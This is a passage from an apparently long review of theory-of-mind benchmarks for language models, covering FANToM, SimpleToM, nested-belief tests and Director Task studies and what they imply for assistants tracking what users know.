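Researchers have also changed details in familiar test items. As Gandhi and colleagues recount, Tomer Ullman altered false-belief stories that earlier models had passed, and the models failed. Natalie Shapira and colleagues built a larger test from such changes. In one item, Mark reads a label that says "orange juice" on a transparent bottle full of beer. He can see the beer, so he should believe the bottle contains beer. Gandhi and colleagues reply that such failures aren't failures to infer beliefs, because GPT-4 succeeded once they added a line saying the character can see through the bottle.

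That reply helps explain the error, but the error is still a failure of perspective-taking, because working out what Mark can see is part of taking his perspective, even if a model that has been told what he sees can infer the rest. Assistants need this ability too, since a user's message won't describe what is visible on their screen.

A human baseline shows whether people agree on the answers to a test's questions. Gandhi and colleagues recruited 20 people, who answered the forward questions well but got only 82% of the true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief items right when inferring beliefs from actions. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about whether the character had noticed the change. For example, Mei might have seen the empty oyster and wanted it anyway. A model that scored 100% on such items would agree with the test's writers more often than people do, but it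 wouldn't necessarily understand Mei better.

Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets of FANToM questions and got everything right in 28 of them (87.5%). With so few sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students skipped the yes-or-no questions and the free-text question, although someone who lists the right people would presumably get the yes-or-no questions right too.

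The strictest safeguard is to require correct answers to every question about the same fact. Kim and colleagues use six question formats that all depend on who heard what, so they describe a model that passes some and fails others as having an *illusory* theory of mind. Hi-ToM's joint accuracy similarly counts an answer about a nested belief only if the model also answered all the simpler questions about that story correctly.

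Joint accuracy requires a model to answer every question up to a given depth correctly, so it falls as the number of questions rises. When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in June 2023, joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the object's real location to nearly zero on the deepest nesting. But a model that got each of the five questions right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would score only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ on the deepest one, even if that question was no harder for it than the others. Joint accuracy therefore shows how far someone can rely on a model's account of a situation, but not whether the model lacks the underlying ability or just slips often.

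None of this addresses the possibility that models have already seen the tests. Ma, Sansom and colleagues point out in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) that training data may include the research papers that describe these tests, and that outsiders can't check whether it does. All six tests were public by August 2024, so current models may well have trained on them. Researchers can generate new stories with the same programs, but a new story about a moved lemon still follows the old pattern.

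### Do these tests measure what an assistant needs?

In all six tests, the model receives all the relevant information and then answers questions about other people. Kim and colleagues call such a model an "omniscient observer". An assistant rarely has all the relevant information, and it also has to decide whether to look something up, ask the user or speak. Ma and colleagues reviewed 21 tests and found only three in which the model participates by perceiving its surroundings, communicating with others and completing a task. They argue for many more tests of this kind and ran a small pilot study in a simulated grid world.

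In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem with these benchmarks to the psychological tests they borrow from. They cite a review in which 17 of 23 classic measures also made the test-taker a passive observer. In another review, three-quarters of 220 measures for children covered only beliefs, not intentions, desires or emotions. Psychologists developed many of these tests to find difficulties in children's social reasoning, rather than to assess the skills a good assistant needs.

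Wang and colleagues also observe that people in this research mostly serve as annotators or as a comparison group, and rarely as users. They would start by studying which behaviors people want from an AI system. For example, an assistant that guesses its user's thoughts too accurately may feel intrusive, and someone using a navigation app may care only about speed and reliability. They would also score whole exchanges, because people often understand each other only after a few corrections. A test could count how many turns a model needs to understand the user correctly, or measure how much its guesses improve with feedback.

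Their paper is an argument and doesn't include such a test. Counting turns could also penalize an assistant for asking a sensible question before touching the server, since one that guesses correctly would finish sooner. The hotel's user might be happier to get a new timeout value than to hear that an afternoon of edits did nothing, so a test based on preferences would still need a separate way to check whether the assistant had understood the user's mistake.

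Riemer and colleagues (2025) make a sharper objection in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. In Wang and colleagues' summary, they distinguish *literal* theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from *functional* theory of mind (responding rationally to others based on those predictions). They report that the best models may be strong at literal theory of mind but tend to struggle with the functional kind. On SimpleToM, another set of stories, models showed a related gap between identifying a character's belief and predicting what the character would do.

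By this standard, even the action version of the item about Marta is a literal test. The model predicts that she will look in the blue drawer, and nothing it does affects her. In a functional version, Marta might write to the assistant that the blue drawer is stuck and ask for a locksmith's number so she can get the master key out. A model could correctly predict that she'll keep pulling at the drawer and still send her only the number, when she needs to know that the key is in the red tin.

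This objection seems right to me as a criticism of what people conclude from the tests, but it doesn't make the tests useless.

These stories are useful mainly because the right answer is known. The writer put Marta at lunch, so she believes the key is in the blue drawer, and no judge has to decide whether a reply was helpful enough. An assistant that wrongly sends the locksmith's number may have misjudged what Marta believes, overlooked that she wants the key rather than an open drawer, or worked out both but not used them. Short questions with matched controls can separate these causes of failure.

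Failing a simple story is also more informative than passing one. A model that misses Marta's false belief when the text states that she was at lunch will probably miss it when it has to infer her absence from a message. This is less true of Hi-ToM's longest stories, where a model can fail because it loses track of the containers. Passing rules out only one cause of bad help, which fits the results Gong and colleagues got with simulated users.

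The two kinds of test work best together, with the model both answering a question about a person's belief or goal and helping that person. *MindZero* (2026) combines them in a grid world and a simulated household. In the household, it uses questions from *MMToM-QA* and a separate test of offering help without being asked. Gandhi and colleagues likewise recommend moving toward settings in which people, or language models playing people, interact with the model being tested. Researchers can still decide in advance what a simulated user has seen and believes, so the correct answer is known even when the model has someone to help.

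## Mistakes about who knows what

To test whether a model tracks *information access*, researchers can show it a conversation and ask who knows a given fact. FANToM does this with conversations that people leave and rejoin. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of its 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 answered every question about a scenario correctly 67.4% of the time. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, and people scored 87.5%. Three other 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also scored above 60%.

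The improvement is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. GPT-4 scored 12.3% when it answered straight away and 26.6% when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step. After they trained Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, on part of FANToM, it scored 53.7% on conversations about topics it hadn't seen. Newer models may have had some of the same training. The rerun also used a language model to score the answers (a *model judge*), whereas Kim and colleagues used fixed scoring rules.

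GPT-5.5 probably does worse than people, but how much worse is unclear. With 174 sets, its true rate could be from about 60% to 74%. The human rate is even less certain because it comes from only 32 sets.

### Why a full list is harder than one person's belief

In the rerun, models did much better at choosing between two accounts of one person's belief than at listing everyone who knew something. GPT-4 had the same difficulty in 2023, while people hardly did:

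| Question | GPT-4, June 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|
| What does this person believe? (two options) | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| Does this person know the answer? (yes or no) | 85.9 | not asked |
| Who knows the answer? (list) | 37.8 | 90.6 |
| Does this person know this fact? (yes or no) | 90.3 | not asked |
| Who knows this fact? (list) | 36.4 | 90.6 |

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A list earns no partial credit, so one wrong name spoils it. FANToM has 2,689 yes-or-no questions of each type for 703 lists, which makes about 3.8 people per list. If GPT-4 judged each person correctly 85.9% of the time, with unrelated errors, it would get $0.859^{3.8} \approx 56\%$ of the first kind of list right. For the second kind, the same calculation gives $0.903^{3.8} \approx 68\%$. (The yes-or-no figures are F1 scores, which aren't quite the same as accuracy, so this is approximate.)

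GPT-4's actual list scores were far below both estimates, so the arithmetic explains only about half of the drop. The rest may arise because a question like "Does Sally know about this?" names the person to check, while a list question requires the model to remember everyone who took part, including anyone who left early, and check each of them.

An assistant usually has to consider what people know without being prompted. For example, it has to ask itself whether the hotel's user knows when the server last started. If the owner and a colleague are also in the chat, it has to consider the same question for each of them.

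### Crediting too many people, or too few

Some of the wrong answers in the rerun imply that a latecomer knows what the others said earlier. In one conversation, Josue says that volunteering in an Ecuadorian village made him rethink what matters to him. Nathaniel joins afterward and talks about a life-changing experience of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he knew Josue's story, which is on the same subject and comes right before his in the transcript.

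The opposite mistake is to leave out someone who clearly heard what was said. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is present throughout, but GPT-5.5 required an explicit sign that Cash had taken this in. People in a group conversation don't confirm every remark they hear, so a model that requires such signs will leave out most of the people who stay quiet. In the rerun, this caution fairly consistently led to lists with too few people.

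By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that when the 2023 models got a list wrong, they more often included someone who didn't know than left out someone who did. Step-by-step reasoning made wrong inclusions less common and, in most models, wrong omissions more common. The 2026 models may therefore leave out people who know partly because they reason more, but the rerun doesn't provide the counts needed to tell.

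Wrongly assuming that a user has seen something can be worse for them than wrongly assuming they haven't. An assistant that thinks the hotel's user hasn't seen the error message, when they have, only repeats what they already know. But if it wrongly thinks they have seen the log, it may never mention Monday's start. When an assistant can't tell what a user has seen, it should probably risk some repetition.

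Some answers scored as wrong are reasonable. In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves. Later Nina enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina wasn't there. A model answered yes, because Collin seems to take Nina for Elena, who was there. That is at least as good a reading of the text. InstructGPT wrote the conversations and may simply have confused the names. But the model's answer fits Collin's point of view better than the official answer does, and the model failed the whole set of questions because of it.

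### The violin experiment with language models

Crediting a latecomer with knowledge of earlier remarks looks like the curse of knowledge, since the model has read those remarks and behaves as though everyone had. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested this bias more directly in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). He gave OpenAI models Birch and Bloom's story in which a violin is moved out of its blue container and the containers then change places. Each model estimated where the violin's owner would look first. The models were told either which container the violin was now in or only that it had been moved.

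GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the blue container a probability of about 100% every time, whether or not it was told where the violin was and whatever level of reasoning effort Yongsatianchot set. It therefore showed no curse of knowledge, unlike the people in the original experiment, who gave the blue container only 59% to 71%.

The two models from 2024 failed without showing the human bias. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the others, as if asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when it was told the violin's location (about 77% for blue) than when it wasn't (43%), the opposite of the human bias. Without the location, it also mostly answered where the violin could be. With the location, it gave 100% either to blue or to whichever container now stood in blue's old place. In the second case, it treated the owner's belief as out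 of date but answered as if she would remember a spot in the room rather than a color.

GPT-5's perfect score may reflect familiarity with experiments like this one, which it had evidently read about. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how *people* would answer, roughly half of its written reasoning referred to research findings, such as studies in which 80% to 90% of participants chose the original container. It also predicted that people would answer 80% to 85% for the blue container, so it overestimated how well they set aside what they know. The perfect score is good evidence that GPT-5 can keep a character's belief apart from the facts in a familiar kind of story, but weak evidence that it can do the same with a server log.

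### A teammate's knowledge and the model's own

The assistant must also know the limits of its own information. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, compared this skill with tracking what others know, using a text game written to be unlike anything in the models' training data. The model plays on a team of two. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass, or it can take a half-point penalty to tell another player something or ask them something.

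When the teammate has to answer, the model should speak up only if the teammate missed a change. When the model has to answer, it should ask only if it left the room while others stayed behind, because they could have moved things after it left. A player who always chose to pass would score 50% on either test.

When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, the more capable models, from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026), averaged 89.3% on the teammate's knowledge and 53.2% on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% and 50%. In a typical failure, someone puts an apple in a box, the model leaves the room, and the question is what the box contains. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed instead of asking its teammate, as if nothing could have changed while it was away. With reasoning, it inferred that the players still in the room might have moved the apple, and asked.

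Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. If the model itself had left the room, its own entry gave what the container held when it left, followed by the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room." The models' average rose from 53.2% to 91.9% for their own knowledge and from 89.3% to 98.1% for the teammate's. So these models could choose the right action once they were told who knew what. The seven weakest models Ackerman could still test gained little from the list, so they also had trouble choosing the right action.

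The models also made mistakes when they didn't have to choose an action. When Ackerman asked six of them whether they knew for certain what was in the container, 61.5% of their answers were right, compared with 95.0% when asked whether the teammate knew.

However, the two tests give the model different information. The story describes what the teammate missed, because the model was in the room to see it. It can't describe what the model missed, so the model has to imagine an event that the text never mentions. This difference, rather than a special difficulty with self-knowledge, may explain some of the gap. The ten human players did about equally well on both tests, which suggests the task is manageable, but Ackerman recruited them from AI alignment groups and suspects they were unusually attentive.

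Like the player who has left the room, an assistant often can't see what has changed since it last looked. Suppose it reads the hotel's log at two o'clock, and at three the user asks whether the server is still running on the old settings. The colleague with the password could have restarted the server in between. An assistant that replies without reasoning may present the hour-old reading as the current state. Reasoning seems to help, since the best models that Ackerman allowed to reason were nearly perfect on both tests.

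Models acting without reasoning also scored lower on other players' knowledge when extra events changed what somebody knew or believed. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge made little difference. This suggests that such models would handle forty routine messages more easily than five in which people come, go and correct each other.

### Characters who know what they can't know

FANToM's questions and the rules of Ackerman's game both make clear that knowledge matters. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026, with results for newer models added later), Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models notice this without being told. They took 500 stories from the internet and rewrote one event in each so that a character acted on information they couldn't have had, for example by recognizing a stranger by name. The models read the original and rewritten versions, in an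 order that was random as far as the models could tell, and judged whether each version was consistent.

Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got 68%, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, got 60%, and people got 76%. The averages conceal opposite habits:

| | Sound stories judged correctly | Flawed stories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 28% | 86% |
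| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 48% |
| People | 82% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every story, including those in which a character knew something they couldn't have known. Gemini 3 Pro found fault with most stories, whether or not they contained a mistake. The human scores came from only two people on 50 questions, so their eight-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be chance.

People also did much better than the models at predicting what a character would do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who runs into the trees and stops beside an injured person. Mark can't see any of this, and he calls Rufus but gets no response. The choice is whether Mark will go looking for Rufus or phone for help for the injured person, and only the first fits what he knows. People chose the answer that fits the character's knowledge 92% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.5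 and 61% for GPT-5.4. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5, which scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest.

When Yang and colleagues added one instruction telling the models to pay attention to what characters know, average accuracy rose by 12.6 points on spotting flawed stories and by 14.8 on predicting actions. GPT-5.4 gained the most. The best score on predicting actions was then 85%, still below that of people who weren't given the instruction. Much of the original failure therefore came from not treating the character's knowledge as relevant.

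More charitably, a model that has Mark phone for help may be predicting the plot rather than what Mark would do, since a writer who mentions a bleeding stranger usually means somebody to find them. The instruction would correct that misunderstanding too. In either case, these models needed to be reminded to consider what the character could know, and a user who asks for a timeout value won't remind them.

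### What newer models get right

By the second half of 2026, leading models rarely misreported whether one person could perceive or understand a single event when the text made this clear. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models scenes in which a character is present while others speak, then asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were right every time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 96.5% of the time. The question is easy because the scene's data list the character's languages or mark the speech as inaudible, but a few small open models still failed it. Phi-4 was right about hearing in only 34% of scenes, and GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the speech in all 288 foreign-language scenes.

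Together with GPT-5's result on the violin story, this suggests that in short, clear cases, strong models now rarely make the crudest error, which is to answer with the facts when the question is about someone's belief. The error reappears when it is harder to work out who knows what. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in September 2026 with open-ended questions about stories and dialogues written to include deception, misunderstandings and delayed news. On questions about one person's belief, GPT-6 Sol scored 92.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 69.5%.

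Nested beliefs remain much harder, and older tests had hidden some of the difficulty. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake being moved and see each other watching, then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" You and colleagues checked how often existing tests need a separate event for each layer of belief. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's deepest questions did, and 36.2% of the nested questions in ToMi. In their own test, every layer depends on a different event:

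| Layers of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% |

The bottom row matters little for an assistant, because few conversations need four or five layers and people got only about 9% of those questions right (though they couldn't reread the stories). The second row is more worrying, because what the user thinks the assistant knows is a two-layer belief. Even when told to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol got only 58% of the two-layer questions right on the half of the test written as stories.

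Progress on such questions also looks slow over a longer period. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* uses a generator called *StorySim* to produce stories of 100 events in which people walk between rooms. GPT-5.4 is three years newer than GPT-4, but it scored only nine points higher when asked where one character thinks a second character believes a third is. Both models did better when asked for the same location without any mention of beliefs, so the length of the story wasn't the whole problem.

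Leading models now correctly list who knows a fact more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. The models in the FANToM rerun still did so less often than people, but the rerun predates GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Whether a model overlooks gaps in its own information seems to depend less on its age than on whether it reasons before acting. Ackerman found no trend of improvement from 2024 to early 2026 among models that answered without reasoning first, so even a new assistant may make this mistake if it skips reasoning to save time.

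## Correct reports of another person's view followed by wrong actions

Suppose the hotel's user can see three backups of the booking data in their control panel. The assistant can also see a fourth, older one, which a colleague made from an account the user can't open. The user writes, "Delete the oldest backup." If asked which backups the user can see, the assistant might correctly list the three, and then delete the colleague's anyway.

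In tests, models often correctly state what another person knows or sees, then predict or act as if that person knew more. Models show a similar gap when they role-play characters. Researchers have mostly concluded that models can work out another person's perspective but fail to use it. Results from October 2026 suggest that the tests themselves cause some of the errors.

### Moldy chips and three questions

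Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for this gap with two-sentence stories. (The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, adds newer models.) In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
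- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story never mentions what Mary sees, so the model has to work out that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Other stories involve hidden flaws in second-hand goods, locked phones, and cheating on another floor of a school. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers accepted on every point.

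They tested 21 models, and these are some of the scores, in percent. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (2024) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
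| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models, almost always recognized that the person didn't know, but it predicted the matching action in fewer than two-thirds of the stories. Models that reason before answering weren't reliably better. Among them, o1-preview predicted actions best, and its successor o1 scored 25 points lower. When Gu and colleagues asked people the questions for 50 of the stories, accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

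The awareness scores are less impressive than they look. Every story has a character who doesn't know something, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score probably reflects a bias toward answering "no" rather than a better understanding of other people. True-belief controls, like those in BigToM, would reveal this bias. Gu and colleagues left them out because a correct answer about a true belief may reflect only the facts, not the character's belief.

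The low scores on the other two questions are harder to dismiss. Random guessing would score around 50%, but GPT-4o consistently judged people by facts they didn't have, calling the person's action unreasonable about 85% of the time.

"Reasonable" is ambiguous, though, because buying moldy chips is a bad idea given the facts but sensible given what Mary knows. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, including one that replaced "not reasonable" with "irresponsible". It would be odd to call Mary irresponsible for missing mold inside a sealed can. Even so, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 30% with any wording, so the ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

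When asked what happens next, a model may be predicting how the story will continue rather than how the person will act, as with Mark and his dog. But GPT-4o's written reasoning sometimes shows a plainer mistake. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control, but it did not address how the neighbor could know.

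Gu and colleagues also describe how such a mistake could hurt an assistant's user. Matt, a professional athlete, often eats at a burger restaurant, and his assistant has read complaints that the meat contains an illegal growth hormone. If the assistant predicts that Matt will refuse the burger, it has no reason to warn him.

### Reminding a model of its own answer

In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt, then asked one of the other two questions:

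| Model | Predicts the action | With the reminder | Judges the action | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

The models could therefore usually infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know", but without the reminder they often didn't take her ignorance into account. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adding one instruction improved predictions about what characters would do.

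A vague instruction to consider "the mental state of all the entities involved" changed the scores for predicting actions by only −2 to +6 points. Telling the models to reason step by step *and* to think carefully about what each person was or wasn't aware of raised those scores to between 87% and 93%, and the judgment scores to between 78% and 87%. But this instruction nearly reveals what is being tested, and real users won't include it in their messages. Other prompts go further and restrict the model to what one person knows.

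The reminder helped much less with judgments. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still did worse than guessing, and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54.6% to 27.2%.

### The Director Task

In a story test, the model predicts what someone else will do, whereas in the Director Task, the participant has to act on another person's request. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a version for people that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2000. A director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, and the director can't see into some of them. The procedure makes clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game. The director asks for "the small candle", but the smallest candle is in a slot that only the participant can see into. The participant should pick the smallest candle that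 the director can see.

Adults still sometimes reach for the object that the person giving instructions cannot see. In a 2004 version of the task by Epley and colleagues, 24% of adults' reaches were errors of this kind, compared with 52% for children aged about six. Adults make fewer errors when a simple rule excludes the same objects, so part of the difficulty comes from having to consider another person's view.

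Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave the task to four OpenAI models in a study from March 2026. The models saw a grid of 16 cells, some with opaque backs, and a request from a user on the other side, such as "select the largest star". They replied with the position of a cell. In some grids, a hidden item also fitted the request, so the model had to set aside something only it could see. In others, no hidden item fitted, and the two views led to the same answer. Prunty and colleagues used both pictures and text grids that marked every hidden cell as blocked:

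| | Share correct when the views agreed | Share correct when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| All four models, pictures and text | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Text only | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Pictures only | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| o3 only, pictures and text | 0.98 | 0.59 |

(The figures are estimates from a statistical model, so the top row isn't a simple average of the two below it.)

The text results matter most here because the models could read which cells the user couldn't see into, without working out any lines of sight, and accuracy still fell by more than half. The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o4-mini, are about as old as o3 or older, and all four are well behind current models.

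*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reported a simpler version with nine newer models. Each of the twelve pictures shows three colored blocks on a table, with a director on the far side and a partition that hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the model should move the medium one.

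The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. When asked in a separate prompt which block to move, they were right only 12.0% of the time and chose the hidden block in 77.8% of cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in none. The models could see the blocks and understood words like "largest", since all seven models that Zhang and colleagues retested without the partition picked the right block every time.

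A further prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, then which block to move. Correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from none correct to ten out of twelve, though GPT-5.4 still got none. Like the reminder in the stories, the extra question seemed to help most models use what they knew.

### When asking makes the choice worse

Two months later, Guo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, found the opposite. They used 160 scenes with three or four numbered blocks. In each, the partition hid the largest block from the director. In the prompt, the director told the model to "move the largest block", and the model had to give the number of the block it would move. In one version, the model first had to identify the blocks the director could see. Each model answered each version 800 times.

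The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt asks what the director sees but also explains that the director doesn't know about the hidden block and isn't referring to it.

| Model | Not asked what the director sees | Asked | Asked, with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
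| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | not tested |

Asking the six GPT models what the director could see made them choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly answered the question correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in about one reply in 28 without the question and in more than nine out of ten with it. A researcher who ran only the version with the question would conclude that Terra understands the director's view and ignores it.

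The effect isn't universal. Guo and colleagues detected no change on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies when asked what the director sees. (They didn't test it without the question.)

Asking a question wasn't enough by itself to cause the errors. On the GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested this way, asking how many blocks were on the table changed the rate of these errors by at most 5.4 points. Telling a model which blocks the director could see also had a much smaller effect than asking it which ones the director could see. On GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, the question about the director's view raised the rate by 19 to 63 points when it came after the request and by 28 to 95 points when it came in an earlier turn.

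### Whose largest block?

Guo and colleagues think that asking a model about the director's view changes how it interprets the request that follows. They compare this to an effect in surveys. People who are asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole may answer the second question as though it excluded the relationship, because they have already covered that. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view.

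The effect of the request's wording supports this. When the six GPT models were asked which number the director *wants* them to move, the rate at which they chose the hidden block fell by 12 to 76 points. When they were asked for the number on "the block that you will move", the rate rose in four of the six. When they were asked only which block the director *means*, first asking them what the director could see raised the rate by at most 3.6 points in the three GPT models compared most directly.

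Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning shows the same pattern. In its reasoning, the model picked the largest block in its own view in 12% of cases without the extra question and 39% with it. In 318 of the 334 replies that then chose the hidden block, the model's reasoning treated the director as unable to see it. In one, the model wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks". Written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the choices.

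Muse Glimmer-30B made a different mistake. When it chose the hidden block, its reasoning nearly always treated the block as visible to the director. The explanation of what the director knows and means barely helped, because the model had misjudged which blocks the director could see.

On the other models, the explanation removed nearly all the errors that looked like a failure to use the director's view. Before Guo and colleagues added it, between 11% and 83% of the GPT models' replies correctly reported what the director could see but chose the hidden block. Afterward, fewer than 1% did, on every model they tested. But even with the explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right block only 53% of the time, mostly because it picked the visible block with the largest *number* painted on it.

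### Why the two studies disagree

In the August study, asking what the director sees made the right move more common, but in the October study it made it less common. GPT-5.5 is the only model in both:

| GPT-5.5 chose the right block | Not asked what the director sees | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0% (0 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) |
| Guo and colleagues | 93% | 80% |

The two studies report similar results when the question is included. It is unclear why, without the question, GPT-5.5 failed every scene in one study and passed nearly all of them in the other.

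Guo and colleagues point out that the two studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and that their data can't show which difference matters. Another difference that may matter is how much the models had already reasoned about the director. Zhang and colleagues describe their plain request as a test without step-by-step reasoning, while Guo and colleagues set every model to medium reasoning. In the October study, Qwen3.8-27B worked out the director's view in 751 of 800 replies without being asked. A question about the director might help a model that would otherwise overlook the director, but mislead one that already accounted for the director. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could run the same scenes with reasoning turned on and off.

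Developers can't yet assume that making an assistant write down what its user has seen will improve what the assistant does next. To find out, they would have to compare its actions with and without that step.

### Separating the three explanations

When a model correctly reports the director's view but then chooses the wrong block, it may be failing to use the director's perspective, the request may be ambiguous, or the test's question about the director's view may have changed the model's choice. If the model fails to use the director's perspective, it should choose the hidden block even when the request is clear and nobody asks about the director's view. If ambiguity causes the errors, they should disappear when the prompt explains what the director means. If the test's question causes them, they should appear only when the prompt includes that question.

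The comparison that can separate them therefore needs four versions of the same prompt, with and without the question and with and without the explanation. Guo and colleagues ran all four on three models. These are the percentages that chose the hidden block:

| Model | Neither | Question only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.6 | 56.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.0 | 85.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
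| GPT-6 Luna | 39.6 | 77.9 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna made nearly all their errors when the request was unclear and the test also included the extra question. GPT-6 Luna often chose the hidden block even without the question, but the explanation prevented most of those errors too. In this task, ambiguity and the test's question together seem to explain most of the errors.

However, the explanation gives the model a conclusion that a good perspective-taker should reach without help: the director's words refer only to blocks the director can see. A fairer test is to tell the model only that the director doesn't know about blocks the director can't see, and let it infer what the request means. With that sentence alone, four of the six GPT models combined a correct report with a hidden-block choice in fewer than 1% of replies. The rate was 6.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 16.3% for GPT-5.6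 Luna. So most of the models could make this inference once they had been told what the director didn't know.

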